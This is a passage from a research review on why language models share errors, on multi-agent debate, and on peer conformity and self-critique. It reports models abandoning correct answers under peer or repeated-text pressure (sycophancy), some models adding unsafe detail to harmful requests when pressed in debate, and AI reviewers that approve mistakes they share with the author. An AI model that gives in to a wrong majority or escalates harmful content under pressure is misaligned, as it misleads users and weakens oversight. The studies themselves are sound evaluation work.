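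Copies of one model share far more of their errors than different models do. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's overall bias, its average error on that question, and the random variation of a single answer. The average error on the question accounted for 90.6% of the variance in the median model. Thirty copies of such a model are therefore worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10, independent agents. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas unbiased answers would have reduced it by at least 74%.

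The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, which would make thirty agents only as useful as 1.65 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model. But the mixture did not clearly beat copies of its best member, and none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

### Whether models of one family err more alike

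Kim and colleagues found a clear effect of model family, but other researchers found a small effect or none. In Kohli's study, pairs of models from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish same-family pairs from others. In the Colombian test, models grouped by ability rather than by developer, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

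Much of this disagreement probably comes from the measures. Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same option, whether right or wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, so this method groups strong models together almost automatically. Kim and colleagues looked only at which wrong option each model chose. A correlation of errors records only whether both models failed, so models from one family could favour the same wrong options without failing on the same questions any more often. The studies also differ in size. Kohli had only two same-family pairs, while Kim and colleagues had about 60,000 pairs in all on the Hugging Face data.

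Even a real family effect may make little practical difference. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models both accept a false claim, mostly using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

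This follows from the formula for joint errors. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Using a reviewer from another family, which lowers their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, cuts joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if that reviewer accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%, joint errors rise to 9.5%, so a reviewer's accuracy can matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

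### Wrong answer keys, hard questions and common text

If an answer key is wrong, models that give the right answer appear to share an error. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical questions that all twelve models tested had missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models agreed on one answer, and the audit found fault with the key in 59 cases. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applied a looser filter to cybersecurity questions, checking those where at least half the models chose the same "wrong" answer. The key was wrong in 24% of the checked cases and right in 65%. Wrong keys therefore seem to be common where agreement is strongest, but they can't explain most of the weaker agreement. The medical audit relied on language models to judge the keys, and those models may have shared the mistakes they were checking.

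Wrong answer keys may explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. As models improve, they get more of the correctly labelled questions right, so mislabelled questions make up a growing share of their remaining "errors". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that benchmarks can inherit wrong labels from one another, so repeating a test on another benchmark may not fix this. For the numerical estimates, though, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged only 5.5% of the answers as possible mistakes, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by about 5%.

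Forecasts don't need an answer key, because events decide who was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that three models from different developers forecast 568 events, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates the models' similarity because the same outcome enters every model's error, which is the forecast probability minus 1 if the event happened and minus 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge about the events.

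Hard questions could also make independent models fail together. To test this, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the original correlation. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. The judges also shared a bias toward "contradiction", which accounted for half of the mistakes on pairs that all nine missed. But human disagreement doesn't fully capture what is hard for a model. Several of the hardest Colombian questions required a document that the models had not received or a ruling issued after their training.

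Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both answered a question about an image incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 27% after the researchers shuffled the questions. The shuffle rules out a shared habit of choosing a particular letter, such as C, but not the possibility that some wrong options were written well enough to mislead any reader.

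Shared training text is a plausible cause of shared mistakes, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. Learning from the same web pages could explain this, but the count alone doesn't show that it does. Spiro lists overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes of the correlated forecasts, but does not separate the three. Training otherwise identical models on different text and comparing their mistakes would be a decisive test. The architecture effect that Kim and colleagues found after adjusting for accuracy is better evidence that common origins matter, although models with the same base architecture often share training data too.

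### Reviewers with the author's blind spots

Suppose an author and a reviewer each answer 30% of questions wrongly, and their errors have a correlation of 0.391. When the author is wrong, the reviewer is also wrong 57% of the time. A reviewer that compares the draft with its own answer could therefore correct 43% of the author's mistakes, compared with 70% if their errors were independent.

Adding reviewers helps less than one would expect from their number. Suppose a typical judge from Kohli's panel is the author and the other eight are reviewers. The author is wrong on about 325 of the 1,000 pairs, and on 51 of these, nearly one in six, no reviewer has the right answer. On 29 of those 51, all eight reviewers share the author's wrong answer, so none would object and the loop would approve the mistake.

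Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also marked stronger models down when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong. In a feedback loop, such a grader could lead the model being graded to replace a correct answer.

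Agreement among copies of the model that wrote an answer is even weaker evidence that the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave to the same science question. At least 40 answers agreed in 77% of the sets, and the majority was wrong in almost half of those sets.

Asking for disagreement may not help either. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes 746 medical questions on which eight candidate answers agreed. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the majority verdicts. When the software retrieved evidence from outside the group against the agreed answer, 14% to 27% of wrong verdicts changed, compared with 3% to 6% of right ones.

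*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer, with the number of reviews held equal. In 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors, two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from the writing model. Song also could not verify the original outputs of the same-model reviews.

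Reviewers can fail for reasons other than shared error. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed their own and each other's code. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Choosing reviewers with different blind spots would not solve this, because none of the ten could reliably tell correct code from incorrect code with the information it had.

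The voting studies measure the answers models give on their own, whereas a reviewer reads a draft and perhaps the reasoning behind it. A written argument may expose a flaw that the reviewer would have missed in its own work, or it may persuade the reviewer to accept a mistake it would not have made. Error correlations can therefore predict which agents start with the same mistake, but not whether they will still make it after a discussion.

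Most of the questions also have a factual answer. In the test that comes closest to a judgement of values, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. Two models' differences from the human ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.65. If the models all gave more weight to a university degree than the researchers did, their "errors" would be correlated even though both views of a good applicant were defensible.

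## Debate experiments on questions with known answers

When a question has a known answer, experimenters can count how many of the agents' answers stay right, change from right to wrong, change from wrong to right, or stay wrong during a discussion. Here is an invented debate with 100 answers.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 28 | 40 |
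| Total after | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Accuracy rises by only two points, although at least 22 answers changed. The agents lost 10 of their 60 right answers, or 17%, and corrected 12 of their 40 wrong ones, or 30%. In general, if a share a of the answers is right at first, and the agents lose a share v of the right ones and correct a share r of the wrong ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − av.

A group that started at 80% with the same v and r would drop seven points, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

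Researchers need control groups as well as counts of flips to learn why agents change their answers. An agent might be giving in to its peers, following a plausible argument or changing its answer only because the software prompted it again.

### Ten copies of one model

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave teams of ten copies of a small open model three rounds to answer hard questions. After the first round, each copy read the other nine's answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning, with the most confident copy's listed first, and then answered again. The most common answer in the last round became the team's answer.

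Two kinds of control team also revised their answers twice and voted. In one, each agent corrected its own answers without seeing the others'. In the other, each agent read reasoning that other agents had written about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text changes answers regardless of its topic.

The maths problems came from GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with unusually large numbers. The multiple-choice questions covered subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly and the average number of tokens (pieces of words) that a team read and wrote per question.

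| Model and test | One agent, one answer | Debate | Irrelevant reasoning | Self-correction | Tokens: debate | Tokens: self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
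| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate never beat self-correction, and it used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Most of the extra tokens were input. On maths, Qwen's debaters used 15,812 input tokens and 2,428 output tokens per problem. The evidence is strongest for Qwen on maths, where the researchers used 1,017 problems. They used 100 questions for every other row, and both of Llama's differences could be due to chance.

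Qwen's maths score more than doubled under every kind of revision, perhaps because the first prompt limited agents to four lines of reasoning. Comparing debate only with one agent's first answer would have made this gain look like an effect of debate. Qwen scored higher with irrelevant reasoning than with debate, but the irrelevant reasoning was sound reasoning about other problems and may have served as worked examples.

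Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute debate's poor results to three failures they call sycophantic conformity, contextual fragility and consensus collapse. They measure conformity by how often an agent adopts the most common answer from the previous round. The rate reached 85.5% for Qwen on multiple choice. On maths it was 73.4% when agents read nine peers and 69.4% when they read two, so two peers had nearly as much effect as nine. But the rate also counts agents that adopted a right answer, so a high rate doesn't show sycophancy.

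The evidence for fragility comes mainly from Ministral, which lost 70% of its right answers in maths debates. Its debaters agreed with each other less than its self-correcting agents did, so they weren't simply copying the majority. The limit on response length may explain the loss. The maths agents could write at most 350 tokens per turn, and Ministral tended to write more after reading its peers. With the same limit on multiple choice, 82% of Ministral's answers were unusable. The researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for that test, and Ministral then lost only 15% of its right answers, but they kept the lower limit for maths.

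Consensus collapse occurs when at least one agent has the right answer but the vote picks another. At least one of Ministral's maths debaters had the right answer on 53.0% of problems, but the team chose it on 20.7%. Consensus collapse also occurs in self-correcting teams. It affected 9.3% of maths problems for Qwen's self-correcting teams, compared with 5.7% for its debaters. The results don't support the researchers' claim that conformity is the strongest predictor of consensus collapse. The correlation between the two is about −0.6 across the six rows, and only about 0.2 without Ministral's maths result.

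There is better evidence that debate removes right answers from a team altogether. Before any revision, at least one Qwen agent was right on 39.7% of the maths problems. After two revisions, that share rose to 70.3% with self-correction and 64.5% with debate.

Debate also made voting less useful. The average Qwen agent was right on 56.1% of maths problems after debate and 54.0% after self-correction, so reading peers' answers seems to have helped individuals slightly. But voting added seven percentage points for the self-correcting teams and less than three for the debaters, whose answers had become more alike, so the self-correcting teams scored higher after the vote. Llama showed the same reversal on both tests. The mathematical models predict this loss of independence.

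### Teams of unequal strength

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested whether models can learn from a stronger teammate, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Teams of three answered questions, then revised their answers twice after reading one another's reasoning. The table compares the accuracy (in per cent) of a vote on the first answers with that of a vote after the debate for six of the ten teams.

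| Team | Common sense | MMLU exam questions | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

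Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and test, including all ten on common sense. Replacing one of three Llamas with a Mistral roughly doubled the loss, even though Llama, the stronger model, still had a majority. Accuracy changed little for the teams with two GPTs and rose on two tests for the team with one of each model, so debate doesn't always lower accuracy when a team has a weak member.

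Wynn and colleagues also found that agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They conclude that strong agents give in to weak ones more often than weak agents learn from strong ones. But strong agents start with more right answers, so they have more chances to change from right to wrong, and the counts alone can't establish this conclusion. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that revised their answers alone, so some agents might have dropped their right answers even without reading anyone else's.

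Their transcripts show that these flips vary. In one, GPT-4o-mini correctly calculates that a die is 25 percentage points more likely to land above 3 than to give two even numbers in a row. After reading the other solutions, it redoes the calculation, puts the chance of a second even number at 2/6 instead of 3/6, and changes its answer to 33.33. This flip came from a miscalculation rather than from simply repeating a peer's answer.

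### Agreeable and contrary debaters

Yao and colleagues tried to measure sycophancy itself, using the larger models Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Across their common-sense debates, the agents that GPT-5-mini rated as more sycophantic also gave up right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. Some of this correlation follows from the measures, because the rating instructions list changing an answer to match others as a sign of sycophancy, and an agent that gives up a right answer has often done that. For judges, the correlation was 0.64.

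The researchers then varied how agreeable the agents were by writing eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that values harmony above accuracy. Two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on common-sense questions, and did worst when both were peacemakers. A Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and did best when both were troublemakers.

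Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two characters, but the evidence is weak. Without character instructions, the Qwen pair scored 83.6% and the mixed pair 81.0%, and the best settings added at most about one point. Those settings came from trying 45 combinations for the first pair and 81 for the second, so luck probably accounts for part of the gain. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, higher than either pair under any instructions.

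The structure of the debate mattered more. On exam questions, a pair of Qwen agents scored 66.6%, almost the same as one agent. Adding a judge raised the score to 71.1%, and adding a third debater raised it to 72.1%. Part of the gain from the third debater may come from voting, since two agents that disagree have no majority. Making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect.

### How many flips need a peer

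Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often agents change their answers without influence from peers. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each agent then answered these questions again under three conditions, starting from its first answer each time. It saw nothing from its peers, only their answers, or their answers and reasoning.

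The agents changed 37% of their answers even when they had no peer responses to read. The wording of the request affects this rate. In a smaller test on science questions, agents changed 9% of their answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider.

The next table sorts the changes by the least an agent had to see before changing its answer. The last two rows include only agents that switched to a peer's answer.

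| What the agent had seen | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Of the 913 changes from right to wrong, 452 happened without any peers, so about half of these harmful flips can't be inter-agent sycophancy.

The 295 agents that dropped a right answer after seeing only their peers' answers did conform. Overall, though, the agents showed some judgement about when to switch. With equal peer support for the new answer, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one 33% of the time and from a right answer to a wrong one 24% of the time, perhaps because they were less sure of their wrong answers.

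Of the agents that started wrong and kept their answer when no peers were present, 49% had no peer whose right answer they could have adopted. Across all 4,900 questions, a vote among the first answers was right 76.2% of the time. This rose to 77.35% after self-correction and was the same after a full exchange of reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. The average agent became more accurate after reading its peers' reasoning, but as with Qwen and Llama, that didn't improve the vote.

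In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied whether agents end up right or wrong when they change their answers. They ran debates among three agents and self-correction by single agents, mostly on difficult maths and science questions. In the 14 combinations of model, test and method they analysed, 53% to 94% of changed answers ended up wrong. Debating with peers often made this worse, but it also happened when agents worked alone. For example, when GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions, 67% of its changed answers ended up wrong in debate and 66% in self-correction.

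Nilayam and colleagues call this pattern "detection without correction", because an agent can suspect a mistake without being able to fix it. They argue that adding rounds or agents can't improve accuracy while most revisions produce wrong answers, but this doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of GPT-4.1's revisions during debate produced wrong answers, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

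They also report that fewer than 2% of revisions began with a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own science answers, it changed 126 of them, and about 43 of those changes were corrections. Accuracy still fell by two percentage points, so the model must have lost roughly 55 right answers, although replies that the software couldn't read may explain part of the fall. An agent can evidently lose many right answers even without a peer's influence.

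### What moves an agent

To find out what makes peers influential, researchers have written the peers' messages themselves. Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agents' accuracy was 5.6% when no peers were right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Most of the improvement came with the second right peer, when the right answer was no longer in the minority.

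Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama-3.1-8B questions that it could answer confidently on its own, followed by messages from a "jury" of other models arguing for a wrong answer. With four jurors against it, Llama moved to the wrong answer on 80% of questions. When one of the four argued for the right answer instead, this fell to 13%. These figures come from a classifier that reads the model's internal state just before it answers, so they may differ from what Llama would write in a real discussion. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar effect of unanimity on Llama-3-8B, which lost much of its accuracy when simulated peers all gave the same answer but little when their answers varied.

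In other trials, Kumarappan and Mujoo presented three anonymous arguments for a wrong answer, and Llama changed its answer on 36% of questions. When they added a sentence stating that all three agreed, the figure rose to 81%, even though this was already clear from the arguments.

Models may conform even when there are no peers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six open models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. The researchers inserted six identical lines, such as "The answer is B", that named no speaker and gave the wrong option the model already found most plausible. The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to check. Attributing each line to a numbered person lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing the lines to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Most of the apparent deference to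 a group was therefore a response to repeated text.

Confident wording had a less consistent effect. Hao and colleagues had a single peer present the same wrong answer in four ways across 500 cases. They picked these cases because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, in per cent.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
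|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and general text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

Claiming to be correct made a large difference only with Qwen3-Plus. GPT-4o agreed more often with text that looked like reasoning but proved nothing than with the bare claim, which is a sign of sycophancy. The same text made DeepSeek less likely to agree. Plausible reasoning was the most persuasive message for all three models. An agent that accepts a convincing false argument has been misled, and calling it sycophantic would suggest the wrong remedy. The messages also differed in length, so the quality of the reasoning may not explain the whole effect.

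In real debates, stated confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Qwen agents with right answers were only one or two percentage points more confident than those with wrong answers. The agents in their experiment still favoured the peer listed first, which was always the most confident one, so the experiment can't separate the influence of confidence from that of list position.

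An agent can also lose track of the question. In one transcript from Wynn and colleagues, the question is what else a concert hall can be used for, and GPT-4o-mini correctly chooses a theatre. After reading its peers' responses, it still calls the theatre a "strong candidate" but switches to a university building to reflect the many uses of concert halls. The question asked for one use, but the agent ended up looking for the option that best summarised the discussion. A vote count would record this small case of drift as an ordinary flip from right to wrong.

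### Preference training or pretraining

Developers first train most assistants to predict text (pretraining), then to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wynn and colleagues suggest that this second stage makes agents too agreeable, because people sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer to a blunt right one. Bertalanič and Fortuna give a similar explanation, but neither team compared models before and after this training.

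Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models that had only been through pretraining with the finished assistants, in four model families and under three kinds of pressure. In 10 of the 12 cases, the pretrained model gave in at least as often as the finished assistant. The largest reported improvement was in Qwen2.5-7B. When the jury's messages appeared in the chat as the model's own earlier replies, the pretrained version gave in on 92% of questions and the finished assistant on 38%.

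They also used a method called activation patching to look for the point inside Llama where the jury's messages take effect. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates an internal state. The researchers ran Llama on a question alone, then again with the jury's messages. During the second run, they replaced the state at one layer with the state from the first run and checked whether this restored the right answer.

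Replacing the state at layer 12 or earlier had no effect. Replacement began to restore the right answer at layer 14, and from layer 18 onwards it undid about 97% of the damage. The jury's influence therefore reaches the answer between layers 14 and 18, out of 32. A high figure is expected at later layers, because the replacement state already contains the answer from the first run. Further tests suggested that the jury weakens the internal signals Llama uses to answer correctly, and the researchers found no separate mechanism for agreeing with others.

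Patching locates the effect but can't show which stage of training caused it. The comparison with pretrained models is better evidence on that question, and it shows that a model can give in to a jury without preference training. Pretraining might be enough because when several sources in a document give the same answer, the text that follows usually gives it too. Hu and Qu's results fit this explanation, since their models followed repeated statements that weren't attributed to anyone.

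Preference training could still add a different kind of deference, such as reluctance to contradict a user, which these experiments weren't designed to detect. The experiments also used scripted messages and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the relative importance of the two causes could differ in larger models or longer debates.

### Remedies and what they cost

Including one juror who argues for the right answer was the most effective remedy that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested. With three jurors, replacing one of the wrong arguments with a right one reduced Llama's errors from 76% to 5%. Errors fell from 98% to 25% when the arguments appeared as Llama's own earlier messages, and from 98% to 44% when they appeared as tool output. A juror who disagreed and named the right answer without arguing for it had 80 to 90% of the effect.

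This remedy requires somebody who knows the right answer. A designer can assign an agent to disagree, but can't ensure it disagrees only when the others are wrong. In these tests, a single wrong juror among four rarely changed Llama's answer, which suggests a mistaken dissenter may do little harm. But the researchers used only questions that Llama already answered correctly, so the risk could be greater on questions where it is unsure.

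Warning a model about its peers takes fewer resources. An instruction to be sceptical of what other models say and check it independently cut Llama's error rate under the named jury from 76% to 11%. The instruction worked less well against forms of pressure it didn't mention. When the prompt stated the wrong answer without citing other models, the error rate fell only from 64% to 50%. The test included no cases in which the other models were right, so it couldn't measure how many useful corrections the warning would block.

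Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told the top 20% to think independently. In this group, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. When the researchers used the answer key to select only agents that had started out right, giving the same instruction to the 20% most likely to adopt a peer's answer raised their accuracy by 14.6 points. The instruction works when given to agents that are already right, but the software can't identify them without a test, a proof checker or some other evidence.

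Isolated self-correction avoids peer pressure, and in the experiments with ten copies it was at least as accurate as debate and used much less compute. But agents also change right answers to wrong ones when they review their own work, as GPT-4.1 did on science questions. Sending only disputed questions for another round, as Hao and colleagues did, at least limits the compute needed.

### How far the results carry

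Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. In a preliminary check on Qwen2.5-32B, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents adopted the majority's answer 95.4% of the time, more often than with any smaller model in their study. So size alone doesn't seem to make agents independent, though a stronger model's majority is also more likely to be right.

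Debate has less room to help or harm stronger models on easy questions. When Nilayam and colleagues repeated Du's debate procedure on grade-school maths, GPT-4.1's score went from 91.3% to 90.7%. Results on harder tests varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 5.4 points on graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4.1's score didn't change. Gemini also revised its answers far less often, so any general claim about whether frontier models benefit from debate would probably be wrong.

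Newer models also differ in how stable their answers are. In tests by Hao and colleagues, asking the models to reconsider, before any peer was involved, changed 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74% of Qwen3-Plus's. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity rates of 79% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest models it covers, and 64% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini in social scenarios. These scenarios had no answer key, so the rates can't show whether either model was wrong to conform.

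Pressure can also push a model towards the truth. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a Claude Haiku model gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones when it met a bare expression of doubt. When it met a fairly confident opinion, it gave up right answers more readily, by 16.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 gave up wrong answers more readily even when the opinion was confident, although some of these estimates rest on very few cases.

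*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in a missing word in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

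Ten participants raised a word's share of the model's choices by an average of 49 percentage points if the model sometimes used that word on its own. The increase was 30 points for a word the model had never used but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. For words the models already used, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

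These models evidently still conform, mainly when they find the group's choice plausible. That could make them safer than the small models when peers make an obvious mistake, but not when the mistake is subtle. However, the participants gave no reasons, so the test wasn't a debate, and choosing a near-synonym isn't an error. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group might lead a model to a distant answer through small, plausible steps. They didn't test this, but a debate over several rounds would be a natural way to do so.

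## Experiments on critique and revision with an AI judge

Questions such as the daughter's have no single correct answer, but a reviewer can still judge replies to them against a written standard. For instance, the reviewer can check whether a reply suggests talking to the mother's carers, even if they don't know which of many good replies is best. Revising a draft against a standard should help if a model notices broken rules in a finished draft more reliably than it follows every rule while writing.

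### Revising against written principles

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a single round of self-critique. Each model wrote a reply with ten or twelve principles in its prompt, then rated the reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating was below 3, the model criticised the reply and rewrote it. GPT-4.1, a stronger model than any of those tested, scored the drafts and final replies on the same scale. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4.1's scores that were 1 or 2, which the researchers counted as violations.

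| Model | Twelve principles: draft | Final reply | Ten principles: draft | Final reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

Violations fell in all six cases, even though the models could already see the principles when they wrote their drafts. Fifty people who rated some of the replies agreed with GPT-4.1 about violations 81% to 89% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. However, a model could satisfy some of the principles, such as including a historical parallel from outside the West, by adding a sentence.

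Critiques may contribute little to the quality of revisions. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and that its revisions scored almost as well without them.

Revision can also damage a good draft. When the standard was just honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, only 0.27% of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings were violations before revision. One cycle of a method adapted from Self-Refine raised this to 0.60%, whereas Reflect, which leaves a draft alone if its own ratings are high enough, ended at 0.20%. The rates of 0.60% and 0.20% probably represent only nine and three violations, so the difference could be due to chance, but Reflect used about an eighth of the tokens.

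### Three agents and a questioner

In *RedDebate* (2025), Asad, Obadinma and colleagues tested whether debating with peers makes models' answers safer. Over three rounds, groups of three small open models answered harmful requests and revised their answers after reading one another's. In one version, a fourth agent running on GPT-4o-mini questioned the debaters about gaps in their reasoning. After the debate, LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, judged whether each answer was safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage judged unsafe on HarmBench, which contains direct requests for harmful help, and on CoSafe, where the harmful request is made indirectly during a conversation.

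| Method | HarmBench: trio 1 | Trio 2 | CoSafe: trio 1 | Trio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Revision alone | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Debate | 28.8 | 34.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| The same, with written lessons | 15.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| The same, with automatic filters | 3.6 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

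Debate with a questioner lowered the HarmBench error rate by 17.7 points for the first trio and 15.5 for the second, while revision alone lowered it by six or seven. The debate figures average all three rounds, so they understate the improvement by the final round. If the first trio's opening answers were as unsafe as its single answers, the error rate in its later rounds averaged about 12%. When each agent in the second trio gave five independent answers, the average error rate was 42.7%, so extra attempts don't explain the gain.

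On HarmBench, though, a single agent that critiqued its own answers using written rules did better than any debate without a memory. On CoSafe, the same method did worse than answering once. The rules may have suited direct requests better than indirect ones.

The last two rows add a memory. Whenever a debate produced an unsafe answer, another model wrote a lesson from it, and agents read relevant lessons in later debates. The filters rejected requests that resembled earlier failures before a debater saw them, so their very low error rates mostly reflect blocked requests. LlamaGuard measured the results, but its labels also determined which debates produced lessons and so influenced later debates. Asad and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on a sample of answers and found it reliable.

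Debate also made some answers less safe. Llama and Phi sometimes began with a short, cautious answer and added unsafe detail when other agents pressed them. Stopping as soon as all three agents gave safe answers would have cut the number of responses by 46%, but it would also have removed some of the failures used to build the memory. Without those failures, the error rate with written lessons rose from 16.0% to 17.8%.

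### Agents that test their own ideas

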